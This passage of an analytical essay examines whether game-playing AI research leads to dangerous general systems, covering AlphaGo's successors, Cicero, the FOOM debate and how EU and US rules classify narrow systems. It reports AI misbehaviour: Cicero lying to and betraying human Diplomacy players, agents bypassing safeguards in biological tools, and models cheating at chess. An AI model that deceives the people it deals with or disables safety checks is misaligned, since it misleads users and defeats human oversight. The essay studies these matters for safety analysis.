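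Narrow systems might still weaken human control gradually. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they can no longer direct the outcome. Their report discusses general-purpose systems, but a collection of narrow ones could plausibly have a similar effect. Bundy expected narrow programs to take over many kinds of work while people coordinated them and handled unusual cases. If people stopped doing so, nobody would be in charge of the overall system, even though each program would still be easy to switch off.

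General agents could also take over the human work in the table. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that combining agents with biological tools creates risks that neither poses to the same degree alone. An agent can choose a suitable tool, prepare its input, interpret the result and pass it to the next tool, all of which used to require an expert. The brief cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards inside the tools won't be enough, because an agent may bypass or disable them.

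The physical work is harder to automate. Teran describes a project in which GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory, but adds that such laboratories can handle only particular procedures and lack a human researcher's flexibility. As these laboratories improve, an agent could carry out more of the steps between a design and a living organism, even if its design tools stay just as narrow.

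## Can research on games lead to dangerous general systems?

A finished Go program can only play Go, and this narrow scope limits its risk. But researchers can apply the method that produced it to other data and other kinds of action, so the method's risk depends on everything people later build with it. AlphaGo's harmlessness is therefore poor evidence that later systems built with its method will be harmless.

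Game research makes general systems more dangerous only if those systems use something from it that their developers would not soon have found elsewhere. Systems developed from AlphaGo prove theorems and design algorithms, and systems developed from poker bots negotiate and reason in ordinary language. These later systems vary widely in how much of the original method they keep.

### From Go to proofs and algorithms

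After MuZero, DeepMind kept the search and changed what counted as a game.

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers, with as few ordinary multiplications as possible. It treated the problem as a single-player game. The position is a block of numbers that represents the work still to do. Each move removes the part that one multiplication can handle, and the player tries to turn the whole block to zeros in the fewest moves. The moves then form a recipe for multiplying any two grids of that size. For four-by-four grids, the best earlier recipe needed 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found one that needs 47, although it works only in an arithmetic whose only numbers are 0 and 1.

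AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, treats proving a theorem as a game, with a proof checker in place of an opponent. The position is a statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The moves are proof steps, and AlphaProof wins when Lean accepts the whole proof. A network first trained on code and mathematical text proposes steps, and a search in the style of AlphaZero explores them. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. A version of Google's general language model Gemini solved five of the next year's six problems in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

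| System | What it reused | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (2017) | AlphaGo's search and self-play | No human games; one method for several games |
| MuZero (2019) | AlphaZero's search | A learned model in place of the rules |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | AlphaZero's search and training | A mathematical problem in the form of a game |
| AlphaProof (2024) | AlphaZero's search and training | A network trained on text first; a proof checker as referee |
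| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Automatic scoring of every attempt | Language models that write programs; evolution in place of tree search |

The systems listed up to AlphaProof are about as narrow as a Go program, since they produce only moves, recipes or proofs. AlphaEvolve uses few of AlphaGo's methods but has a wider range of uses, because it writes programs that people run on computers. It uses Gemini to propose changes to a program, and DeepMind reported that one resulting improvement cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

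### Poker methods in defence work

The poker methods needed less adaptation for military planning than AlphaZero needed for mathematics. Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus with Noam Brown, founded the company Strategy Robot. Wired reported in January 2019 that the company had received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, in support of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Sandholm would not describe the projects, but said the technology could handle simulated decisions such as where to place military units. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also run a programme to apply the theory of games with hidden information to military decisions.

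The calculation resembles the one that sets the bluffing rate in poker. Suppose an attacker can strike one of two depots, worth 3 and 1, and the defender can guard only one. A guarded depot loses nothing. If the defender guards the larger depot with probability p, the attacker expects to gain

larger depot: 3 × (1 − p)

smaller depot: 1 × p

The two are equal when p = 3/4. The defender should therefore randomly guard the larger depot three times in four, and will lose 0.75 on average wherever the attacker strikes.

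People have to supply the values of the depots, and the solver cannot detect errors in them. If the smaller depot is really worth 3, an attacker who knows this will strike it every time and gain 2.25 on average. Supplying wrong values is the mistake Wiener feared in his war game. A solver that only advises planners has no effect unless they act on its advice, but the method works equally well for people who would connect it to weapons.

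### Cicero

Brown's next project after poker was Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players negotiate in private and then write down their moves in secret, and their promises aren't binding. A program trained only against copies of itself may settle on habits that human allies don't share, so Brown and colleagues at Meta gave their program, Cicero, a model of how people play. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, a 2023 interview, Brown illustrates what such a model needs by comparing two predictors of a human driver. He prefers one that is right 98% of the time and otherwise wrong only about the driver's use of the indicator to one that is right 99% of the time but otherwise predicts that the driver will go off a bridge.

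Cicero's planner combined this model with a relative of the regret-based methods in Libratus. When the other players' strategies are fixed, its rule comes to

probability of a move ∝ τ × e^(Q/λ)

Here τ is the probability that the model of human play assigns to the move, Q is the planner's estimate of the move's result, and λ controls how closely Cicero follows human play. Suppose people attack 10% of the time and defend 90%, and the planner's estimate is 0.6 for attacking and 0.5 for defending. With λ = 0.1, Cicero would attack 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it would almost always attack.

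A language model then wrote the messages. It was trained on internet text and then on messages from about 40,000 human games. For each message, it was given the moves the planner had chosen for Cicero and the moves the message should encourage the recipient to make. Filters discarded drafts that were nonsensical or didn't fit the plan.

In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' 12.4%, and it finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. No player sent a message during the games suggesting they suspected Cicero was a program. Each round of negotiation lasted five minutes, so the results don't show how Cicero would do against the best players with more time to talk.

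Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of deception by AI systems. In one game, Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed this. Another time, after a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

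Cicero's defenders argue that its messages had to match its plan when it sent them, and that a later search could change the plan and break an earlier promise. That explains some betrayals but not the one in the North Sea, where the agreement with Germany came before the promise. Nothing in the planner's objective rewarded keeping promises. The excuse about a girlfriend needs no strategic explanation, since a model trained on human chat will produce human excuses. Cicero also does not seem to have won by lying well. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games in 2024 and found that it consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

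Meta also answered that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy. This argument from scope is fair for the finished program, though Cicero's scope was already wider than that of Libratus because people read its messages and acted on them. The argument doesn't address Cicero's method, which shows how to attach a planner to a language model.

### Computing before answering

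Noam Brown traces his interest in reasoning to an earlier poker bot's loss to professionals in 2015, which he describes on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The professionals sometimes thought for minutes about a hard decision, while the bot immediately played a strategy it had worked out in advance. When he added search during the hand, even a little helped far more than all the work on larger precomputed strategies. In a 2024 talk, he said that 20 seconds of thinking helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

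Brown told Imbue that language models still used a fixed amount of computation for each answer. He said the methods for using more computation in poker and Go were specific to those games, and that a truly general method would unlock a lot of potential. He joined OpenAI that year and worked on o1, which the company released in September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, it solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, and its results improved as it spent longer thinking.

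A lesson about where to use computation carried over from Libratus to o1, but very little of the algorithm did. o1 reasons in text, with no tree of legal moves and no equilibrium to approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried AlphaGo's kind of tree search while developing its reasoning model R1 and failed to make it work well. A text has too many possible continuations, and a network that judges unfinished reasoning is hard to train. DeepSeek got its results more simply, by rewarding the model when its final answer was correct.

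Extra computation also matters more for safety in a general model than in a game program, because a general model with tools can use it to make better plans for anything those tools can reach. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown and his interviewer, Francois Chaubard, discuss how this affects safety tests. If a company tests a model with $10 of computation per task and a user spends $1,000, the user in effect has a more capable model than the company tested.

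### Do simple games improve reasoning elsewhere?

Some researchers now train language models on games directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had models play noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game against themselves. (DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory helped to fund the work, though nothing in the experiment was military.) One model plays both sides, and training strengthens or weakens its responses according to

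credit = result of the game − average result for that game and seat

Without the second term, a player would get credit for having a favourable seat. When Liu and colleagues left the term out, the models gradually stopped writing any reasoning.

Three other teams have since used the same games. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (*MARSHAL*, 2025) and Feng, Yin and colleagues (*Stratagem*, 2026) compared SPIRAL with their own methods. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*GameSmith*, 2026) trained models to imitate a larger model's play, then added self-play. The table gives average scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each team used its own set of tests, but the average shown for Feng and colleagues covers the same eight tests as the average for Liu and colleagues.

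| Who tested | Model | Before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.1 | 37.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, after imitation | 60.6 | 62.5 |
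| Li and colleagues | Mistral-Nemo, after imitation | 42.7 | 42.9 |

The best-known result, a gain of 10.5 points, has not held up well. Feng and colleagues used SPIRAL's official code on the same model and gained 4.4 points, about half of it from a single mathematics test. On another test the score fell from 50% to 45%. They were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to maximize SPIRAL's score, but a robust effect should survive that. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, every model trained on games did worse than before on graduate-level science questions when it worked alone. Their own method gained 3.5 points on average when several copies of the model debated the answers.

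It is also unclear how much the games themselves contribute. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, it scored 60.8, compared with 60.6 for imitation on SPIRAL's three games. When they removed the written reasoning and kept only a game's moves, the score fell to 28.8, below the model's 45.5 before training. Imitating play on the three games did not help Mistral-Nemo. A wider range of games did help, raising the average score from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23.

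Results from Qwen models need particular caution. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that these models improved on a common mathematics test even when training rewarded them for the wrong things, because they had memorised some of the test's problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports large gains of this kind for Qwen3-8B and none for comparable Llama and OLMo models. Memorisation can't fully explain the results of Liu and colleagues, because they also gained 8 points with a model outside the Qwen family, and training against an opponent that moved at random made their model worse.

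The experiments show that training a general model on a harmless game can change what it does on other tasks, although a gain of a few points doesn't make it dangerous. KataGo, by contrast, could not learn algebra through any amount of self-play.

### Text or games?

One objection to blaming game research is that general models owe their breadth to text, and Brown largely agrees. He told The Transcript Desk that learning from scratch was the dominant approach in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, from about 2017 to 2021. It worked in Go but not in StarCraft, which has far more possible actions. Training on internet text then worked so well that its results were hard to dispute.

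The experiments suggest the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained language models on chess, using a strong chess network to grade every move. All the models stopped improving far below expert level, apparently because they had learned too little about chess from text. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined a model that sets itself programming problems. Self-play made the model more likely to succeed within a few attempts, but the original model did at least as well when both had many attempts, so self-play seems to have made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. Longer training isn't an easy remedy, because self-play with language models often collapses after early gains (*R-Diverse*, 2026).

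Text therefore supplied most of the broad competence and the world model that a dangerous system would need. Training by trial and reward matters more for another of the four conditions for a catastrophe, a reason to act. A model trained on outcomes learns whatever raises its score, which in some cases includes cheating, while a model that only imitates text has no score to raise. Game programs were the most famous demonstration of how far such training can go, but they were not its only source. The basic rule for adjusting a network by reward, which SPIRAL also uses, dates from 1992. Without AlphaGo, reasoning models would probably have come later, but it is hard to believe they would never have come.

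### What did AlphaGo Zero foreshadow?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, began debating how suddenly general AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected "FOOM", which he defined as a local jump in capability over weeks or hours that leaves one system far smarter than anything else (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). Hanson expected slower growth spread across many companies, because he thought broad ability would need much accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts.

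Nine years later, AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier Go program after days of self-play. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. The program discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. It came from one laboratory and had a simpler design than its predecessors. In about two years, Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

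Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero had joined many simple computing tools that already beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He thought success in one domain was hardly evidence about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

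AlphaGo Zero's success is slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. Yudkowsky's view made it a little more likely, since Hanson had played down the importance of a system's basic design. But Go has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games, and both men could have expected a simple program to succeed occasionally under those conditions.

Later events have counted against parts of both views. One network trained on text can write programs, prove theorems and give legal advice, so general models did not have to be assembled from specialised parts. Hanson also thought more highly than Yudkowsky of Cyc, a long project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says Yudkowsky was obviously right about it. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff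 Speeds* observes that this looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than work on copying brains. Hanson's timeline of centuries also looks far too long.

On the other hand, the human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without became the main training material for general models. These models improved over years, and several companies stayed roughly level. Phan and colleagues' cheating tests in 2026 covered models from seven developers, which isn't what a sudden local jump would produce. According to Longterm Wiki, a review of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's specific predictions gave Hanson a slight advantage, while Yudkowsky says reality turned out far on his side. Both can be partly right, because the review scored individual forecasts and Yudkowsky is talking about the general direction.

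Brown's experience is a reason to be cautious about confident predictions on this question. In late 2017, after Libratus had won, he was more than 90% sure that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. About a year and a half before that deadline, he told The Transcript Desk that the prediction was not looking great.

Whether an AI will rapidly improve itself, the central part of Yudkowsky's forecast, remains an open question. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a small step of that kind, and Brown sees no barrier to AI systems eventually writing research papers and running the experiments. Jumps like AlphaGo Zero's are most plausible where a computer can check each attempt with little computation, as it can with formal proofs and many programs. This is only partly true of AI research, because testing an idea for training a better model may need a long and expensive run. AlphaGo Zero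 played 4.9 million games in three days. Running that many experiments one after another, at one day each, would take more than 13,000 years, although a company can run many at once and a good researcher, human or not, would need far fewer.

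## How do risk frameworks and laws use narrowness and transparency?

Developers gradually brought the methods behind AlphaGo into general systems, so anyone who wants to treat narrow and general systems differently has to decide where to draw the line. Most people who have tried based it on what a system can do or how much computing went into it, and hardly anyone based it on how well the developers understand the system.

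### Measuring generality

*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) borrows a method from the statistics of exams that accounts for each question's difficulty. Testers give an AI agent many tasks, sort them by difficulty and plot its success rate at each level. The curve normally falls as the tasks get harder. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, and the steepness of the fall is its generality.

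An agent is more general if its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get harder. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to level 5 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5, since 1 × 5 = 0.5 × 10. But the first agent is more general because it has no gaps below level 5, while the second fails at some very easy tasks. The second might be a specialist, like an agent that can cross a grid only when the goal is in the upper half, because that is where the goal usually was in training.

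The area is also more useful than an average success rate. Adding thousands of impossible tasks to the test would push the average towards zero but leave the area unchanged.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo's third measure is control. By this they mean how deliberate and repeatable an agent's behaviour is, not whether people can stop it:

control = Hₘₐₓ − H

H is the entropy of the agent's positions, which measures how widely it spreads its time among them, and Hₘₐₓ is the largest possible value of H. On a grid of 16 squares, an agent that spends equal time on every square has an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits and a control of 0. An agent that spends equal time on only the four squares of a direct route has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so its control is 2.

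They expect risk to rise with capability and generality and to fall with control, with some qualifications. Incompetent systems are also dangerous, but usually in ways people can foresee. Once an agent is better than people at a task, they can't fully predict how it will do it. A more general agent has more abilities to check, but it is also more dependable on easy tasks than an equally capable agent with gaps in its abilities.

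Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that control makes an agent safer, using a grid with pits that the agent can't escape. An agent that keeps to a route that reaches the goal is less likely to fall into a pit, so more control should mean less risk. They derive this from the definitions and report no test of it. The argument is also weakened because they calculate control only on grids where the agent nearly always reaches the goal, and so can rarely have fallen into a pit. Most falls would happen on the grids they leave out. They also acknowledge that deliberate behaviour is reassuring only if what the agent is trying to do is safe.

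Their measure of generality doesn't capture breadth across very different kinds of task, as they also acknowledge. The result depends on which tasks the testers choose. A chess program that solves every puzzle up to an extremely hard level would have a curve that drops almost vertically, so it would count as highly general although it can only play chess. If the testers added translation, driving and medical diagnosis, the same program would solve only a small share of the tasks at each level, and its curve would be low and flat.

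The measure could still be useful within a single game. For example, a test of KataGo that included rings of stones would show that it fails on some easy problems. The measure is therefore better at revealing unreliable behaviour than at describing a system's scope.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, gives a simpler account of what makes a system dangerous. He names three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at tasks). He thinks the great danger lies in systems with high levels of all three, a combination only humans have had so far. Such a system could replace people outright and might escape their control.

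A system with only one of these properties is much easier to manage. His examples are an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general), and AlphaGo, which he calls "capable but narrow and very controllable".

Aguirre gives a better reason for trusting narrow systems than the usual argument from transparency. He treats a system's scope, the sorts of things it does, and its actual results as three separate matters. Nobody can predict the moves of a top chess program, but people can predict that it will go on playing chess. A general model can surprise people on all three. GPT-4 was trained to generate text accurately, and it developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

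In this version of the argument, the program is safe because its scope is limited, and understanding it matters only because that lets people confirm the limit. People can misjudge the limit, as the students in the tic-tac-toe tournament did.

In May 2026, more than 100 experts from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their agenda reproduces Aguirre's diagram of the three overlapping properties. It describes AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a robotic lawn mower as easy to control because each has only one of the properties. A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would be both autonomous and highly competent. The experts still see a negligible risk of losing control of it, because it could only drive. It could kill people in a crash, but that risk is separate from loss of control.

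The Singapore experts suggest ways to reduce each property in a general model. Developers can restrict an agent's actions by confining it to an isolated environment, and they can use a weaker model when a job doesn't need a strong one. They can also try to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous subject, which reduces its generality. So far, even the best unlearning methods for models that anyone can download and modify withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Removing an ability from a general model is evidently much harder than building a Go program without it.

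### Where the game programs fall

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes regulations that sort AI systems into tiers, mainly by how many of the three properties each system has to a high degree.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Requirement before training | Requirement before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
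| 1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal verification that it meets its specification, including a kill switch that can't be removed |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

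AlphaFold is in Tier 1 because it is better than any human at its task but neither autonomous nor general. GPT-3, an early language model, is also in Tier 1 because it is general but not very competent. OpenAI's o3 is in Tier 2. The institute lists MuZero, the DeepMind program that learned its own model of each game, as strong in both generality and intelligence, so it belongs in Tier 2 or higher.

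The institute doesn't classify AlphaGo or Libratus. Both clearly have strong intelligence, which means matching human experts at what the system does best, and both are weak in generality. Their autonomy is harder to classify. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks "and/or" take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. AlphaGo chose its own moves and Libratus chose its own bets, much as a financial trading bot chooses its own trades, and the institute lists trading bots as strongly autonomous.

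| Program | If a whole game counts as a many-step task | If only real-world actions count |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Libratus | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| MuZero | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |

On the first reading, MuZero, a program that plays Go and Atari games, would need the same formal proof of controllability as an artificial general intelligence. Nobody can have intended that, but the reading follows naturally from the institute's wording, so the definition needs to distinguish acting alone in a game from acting alone in the world.

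MuZero's rating for generality also looks wrong. The institute defines strong generality as a wide scope of application, success at tasks the model wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. MuZero's training method fits part of that description, but a network trained with it for Go doesn't, because playing chess would require training another network. Aguirre also classifies chess programs as narrow and MuZero as general-purpose. Rating the method would make sense in a rule about research, but the tiers apply to trained and deployed systems.

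If Libratus did fall into Tier 2, its makers could easily meet the requirement by pointing to the few actions open to it and the limit on its chips, without explaining any of its strategies.

Counting properties also ignores what a system is connected to. A crude missile-warning program with the authority to launch would be strongly autonomous, but it need not be general or match a human expert, so it could be placed in Tier 1 with AlphaFold. Aguirre recognizes part of this problem in a note, where he says that an expert AI system for virology should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and takes no actions itself. That exception is sensible, but it means that regulators can't rely on narrowness alone to decide how strictly to regulate a system.

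### Chess programs under European law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside many of them. Some chess programs aren't AI systems under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret the term, and several legal summaries describe what falls outside it. *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, gives the example of a chess program that assesses positions without learning from experience. The National Law Review describes the excluded programs as those based solely on minimax, the kind of search that Samuel's checkers program used.

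Samuel's checkers program used that kind of search. It would probably have fallen outside the definition with fixed weights written by Samuel, but inside it once the program learned its weights from experience. AlphaGo and Libratus also learned, so they would presumably count as AI systems.

This exclusion is the closest the Act comes to exempting a system because people understand it. According to Burges Salmon, another law firm, the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons". But the test is who wrote the rules, and people can write rules without foreseeing their effects. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash followed a one-line, human-written rule, so it would probably be excluded. Cepheus would probably be covered because it learned its strategy, even though its makers calculated how much a perfect opponent could win from it. The exclusion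 separates AI from ordinary software, so an excluded system isn't necessarily safe.

For programs that do count as AI systems, the Act's rules depend largely on how the program is used. The European Commission classes AI-enabled video games as minimal or no risk, a category for which the Act introduces no rules. The Council of the EU likewise lists video games in this category, along with spam filters. The Act's treatment of games follows the argument from scope, since it doesn't require anyone to show how a game's AI works.

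The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is hard to check directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose these outputs because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, while image and video generators can produce a wide range of content.

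A model that passes the test still isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that fails can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission's examples include a model trained specifically to play chess or video games with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. If it can't generate any of the listed outputs, it fails the test, and its narrow abilities confirm that it isn't general-purpose. A speech-transcription model trained with the same amount of computing passes the test because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose either if transcribing is all it can do well.

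Scope is therefore the deciding factor, and computing power is a convenient indicator of it. Successful narrow programs would rarely reach the computing threshold anyway. Aguirre's figures imply that training AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, one five-hundredth of the threshold.

The Commission changed its view of what counts as narrow while drafting its guidelines. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published in April, set the threshold at 10²² operations and included no example of a game-playing model. It suggested that a model trained only on computer code might fall outside the rules because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The July guidelines drop that example and count code as text. The change was wise because a model that writes code can produce instructions for almost anything a computer controls.

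A company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model rarely becomes responsible for it as a provider. The European Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. The fine-tuning on flawed code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, for example, would have used only a tiny fraction of that amount.

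### Does understanding a system excuse it?

The Act adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk. The developer can dispute this, but must show that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models, using evidence such as its design, training data and test results. The European Commission says that safety precautions don't remove a model from the category, though they can help the developer meet its duties.

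So a developer's knowledge of a model can help exempt it only by showing that the model isn't very capable. The rule is reasonable because, if good precautions exempted a model, its developer would no longer have to keep checking whether they worked.

The Act's transparency requirements concern disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must describe them to regulators and to companies that build on them, and must publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly, including its weights, may avoid some of this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. But publishing a model's weights doesn't mean anyone can explain them, as KataGo showed.

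American state laws also base coverage on both scope and computing power. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A Go program would not qualify, however much computing power its makers used. The "transparency" in SB 53's official title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also refers to disclosure.

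By contrast, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 didn't require a model to be general. Its main definition covered any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing, so a Go program above those thresholds would have counted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

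| Rule | Does scope matter? | Does computing power matter? | Does understanding excuse a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Tiers 0–3 | Yes, through generality | No | No; stricter tiers demand proof of safety |
| Future of Life Institute, Tier 4 | No | Yes, it decides | No |
| EU definition of an AI system | No | No | Not directly; rules written wholly by people are excluded |
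| EU general-purpose model | Yes, it decides | Yes, as a clue | No |
| EU systemic risk | Yes; only general-purpose models count | Yes, as a presumption | No; precautions don't remove the label |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No | Yes, with cost | No |

This pattern has a practical reason. A developer can estimate how much computing a training run will need before it starts, and a regulator can check what kinds of output a model produces. Neither can easily measure how well anyone understands the finished model. The institute's upper tiers do require something like understanding, but as a condition for deploying a system the rule already covers.

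That condition may be impossible to meet at present, which would make Tier 3 work much like a ban. Aguirre says that people can formally prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he hopes that AI will extend this to much larger ones. The Singapore experts concluded that such methods were neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems.

### The proposal to build tools instead

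Aguirre wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants companies to build what he calls Tool AI, which includes narrow programs such as AlphaFold, but also general models that answer questions without acting, and general systems no more capable than people. Developers could combine these tools into larger systems, provided that people could follow what the parts were doing and still made the important decisions. He argues that this approach would sacrifice surprisingly little. Medical researchers, for instance, could use powerful tools to speed up their work without an AI system that replaces them.

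One objection is that AI systems built as tools can become autonomous. Aguirre concedes in a note that greatly increasing any of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. The language models that cheated at chess in Palisade's tests needed only surrounding software that let them run commands to act on their own.

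He suggests training models to plan only a short way ahead, or to avoid questions about what to do. The first would make a model worse at long tasks, and the second would make it less helpful, so a competitor could gain customers by leaving out either restriction.

Customers also have a reason to want autonomy. Aguirre points out that a system which gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a task of 20 steps only about half the time:

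0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

At that rate, a person needs to check the work as the system goes. If reliability rises to 99.9% per step, the system will finish 98% of such tasks correctly, and the person will become the slowest and most expensive part. Aguirre thinks that general models remained tool-like largely because they weren't yet good enough for people to trust them with complex actions.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a broader form of this objection in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, because waiting for human approval is slow. He also argued that agents should be better at learning, since they can choose which data to examine and which calculations to run.

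Generality is also commercially attractive. As Aguirre puts it, a company with a narrow product must choose a market, while one with a general model "can try all of them at once". He adds that narrow AI was never the field's real goal. DeepMind, for example, set out to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

Supporters of the proposal accept that the market pushes this way and want the law to counter it. Aguirre would make developers of systems that are strong in all three properties strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if no one proved them at fault. Every company involved in producing the system could be liable. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or by giving sufficient guarantees of safety. He would also cap computing at the levels in Tier 4, which would make systems built from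 smaller parts more competitive.

Liability is the more promising of these measures, because it gives a company a financial reason to keep a system narrow even when customers want more. But it would only weakly deter the worst outcomes, since nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe. Aguirre agrees that liability can't replace regulation for risks on that scale. He also expects the caps to become harder to enforce as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, and thinks they will eventually require international agreements.

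The Future of Life Institute argues that artificial general intelligence is not inevitable, because countries have successfully banned profitable technologies before, such as human cloning and biological weapons. These examples show that restraint is possible, but neither technology had a mass market when governments banned it. The institute also argues that a country that built an uncontrollable system would endanger itself most, so any lead over its rivals would be short-lived. This argument works only on governments that believe the system would be uncontrollable, since a government that expects to control it will see an advantage in building it first.

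Aguirre's proposal to assemble systems from tools has another weakness. He says such a system could be highly general and highly capable as a whole, even if none of its parts came close to being both. The narrowness of the parts would then not limit what the system could do. Its safety would depend on people continuing to make the important decisions, and they would have the same reasons as before to hand those decisions over.

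Keeping AI narrow would limit some fields more than others. Biologists might lose little, since single-purpose tools were still beating large general models at specific tasks in 2026. Mathematicians might lose more, since a general model beat AlphaProof's Olympiad result only a year later, without needing translated problems or extra time.
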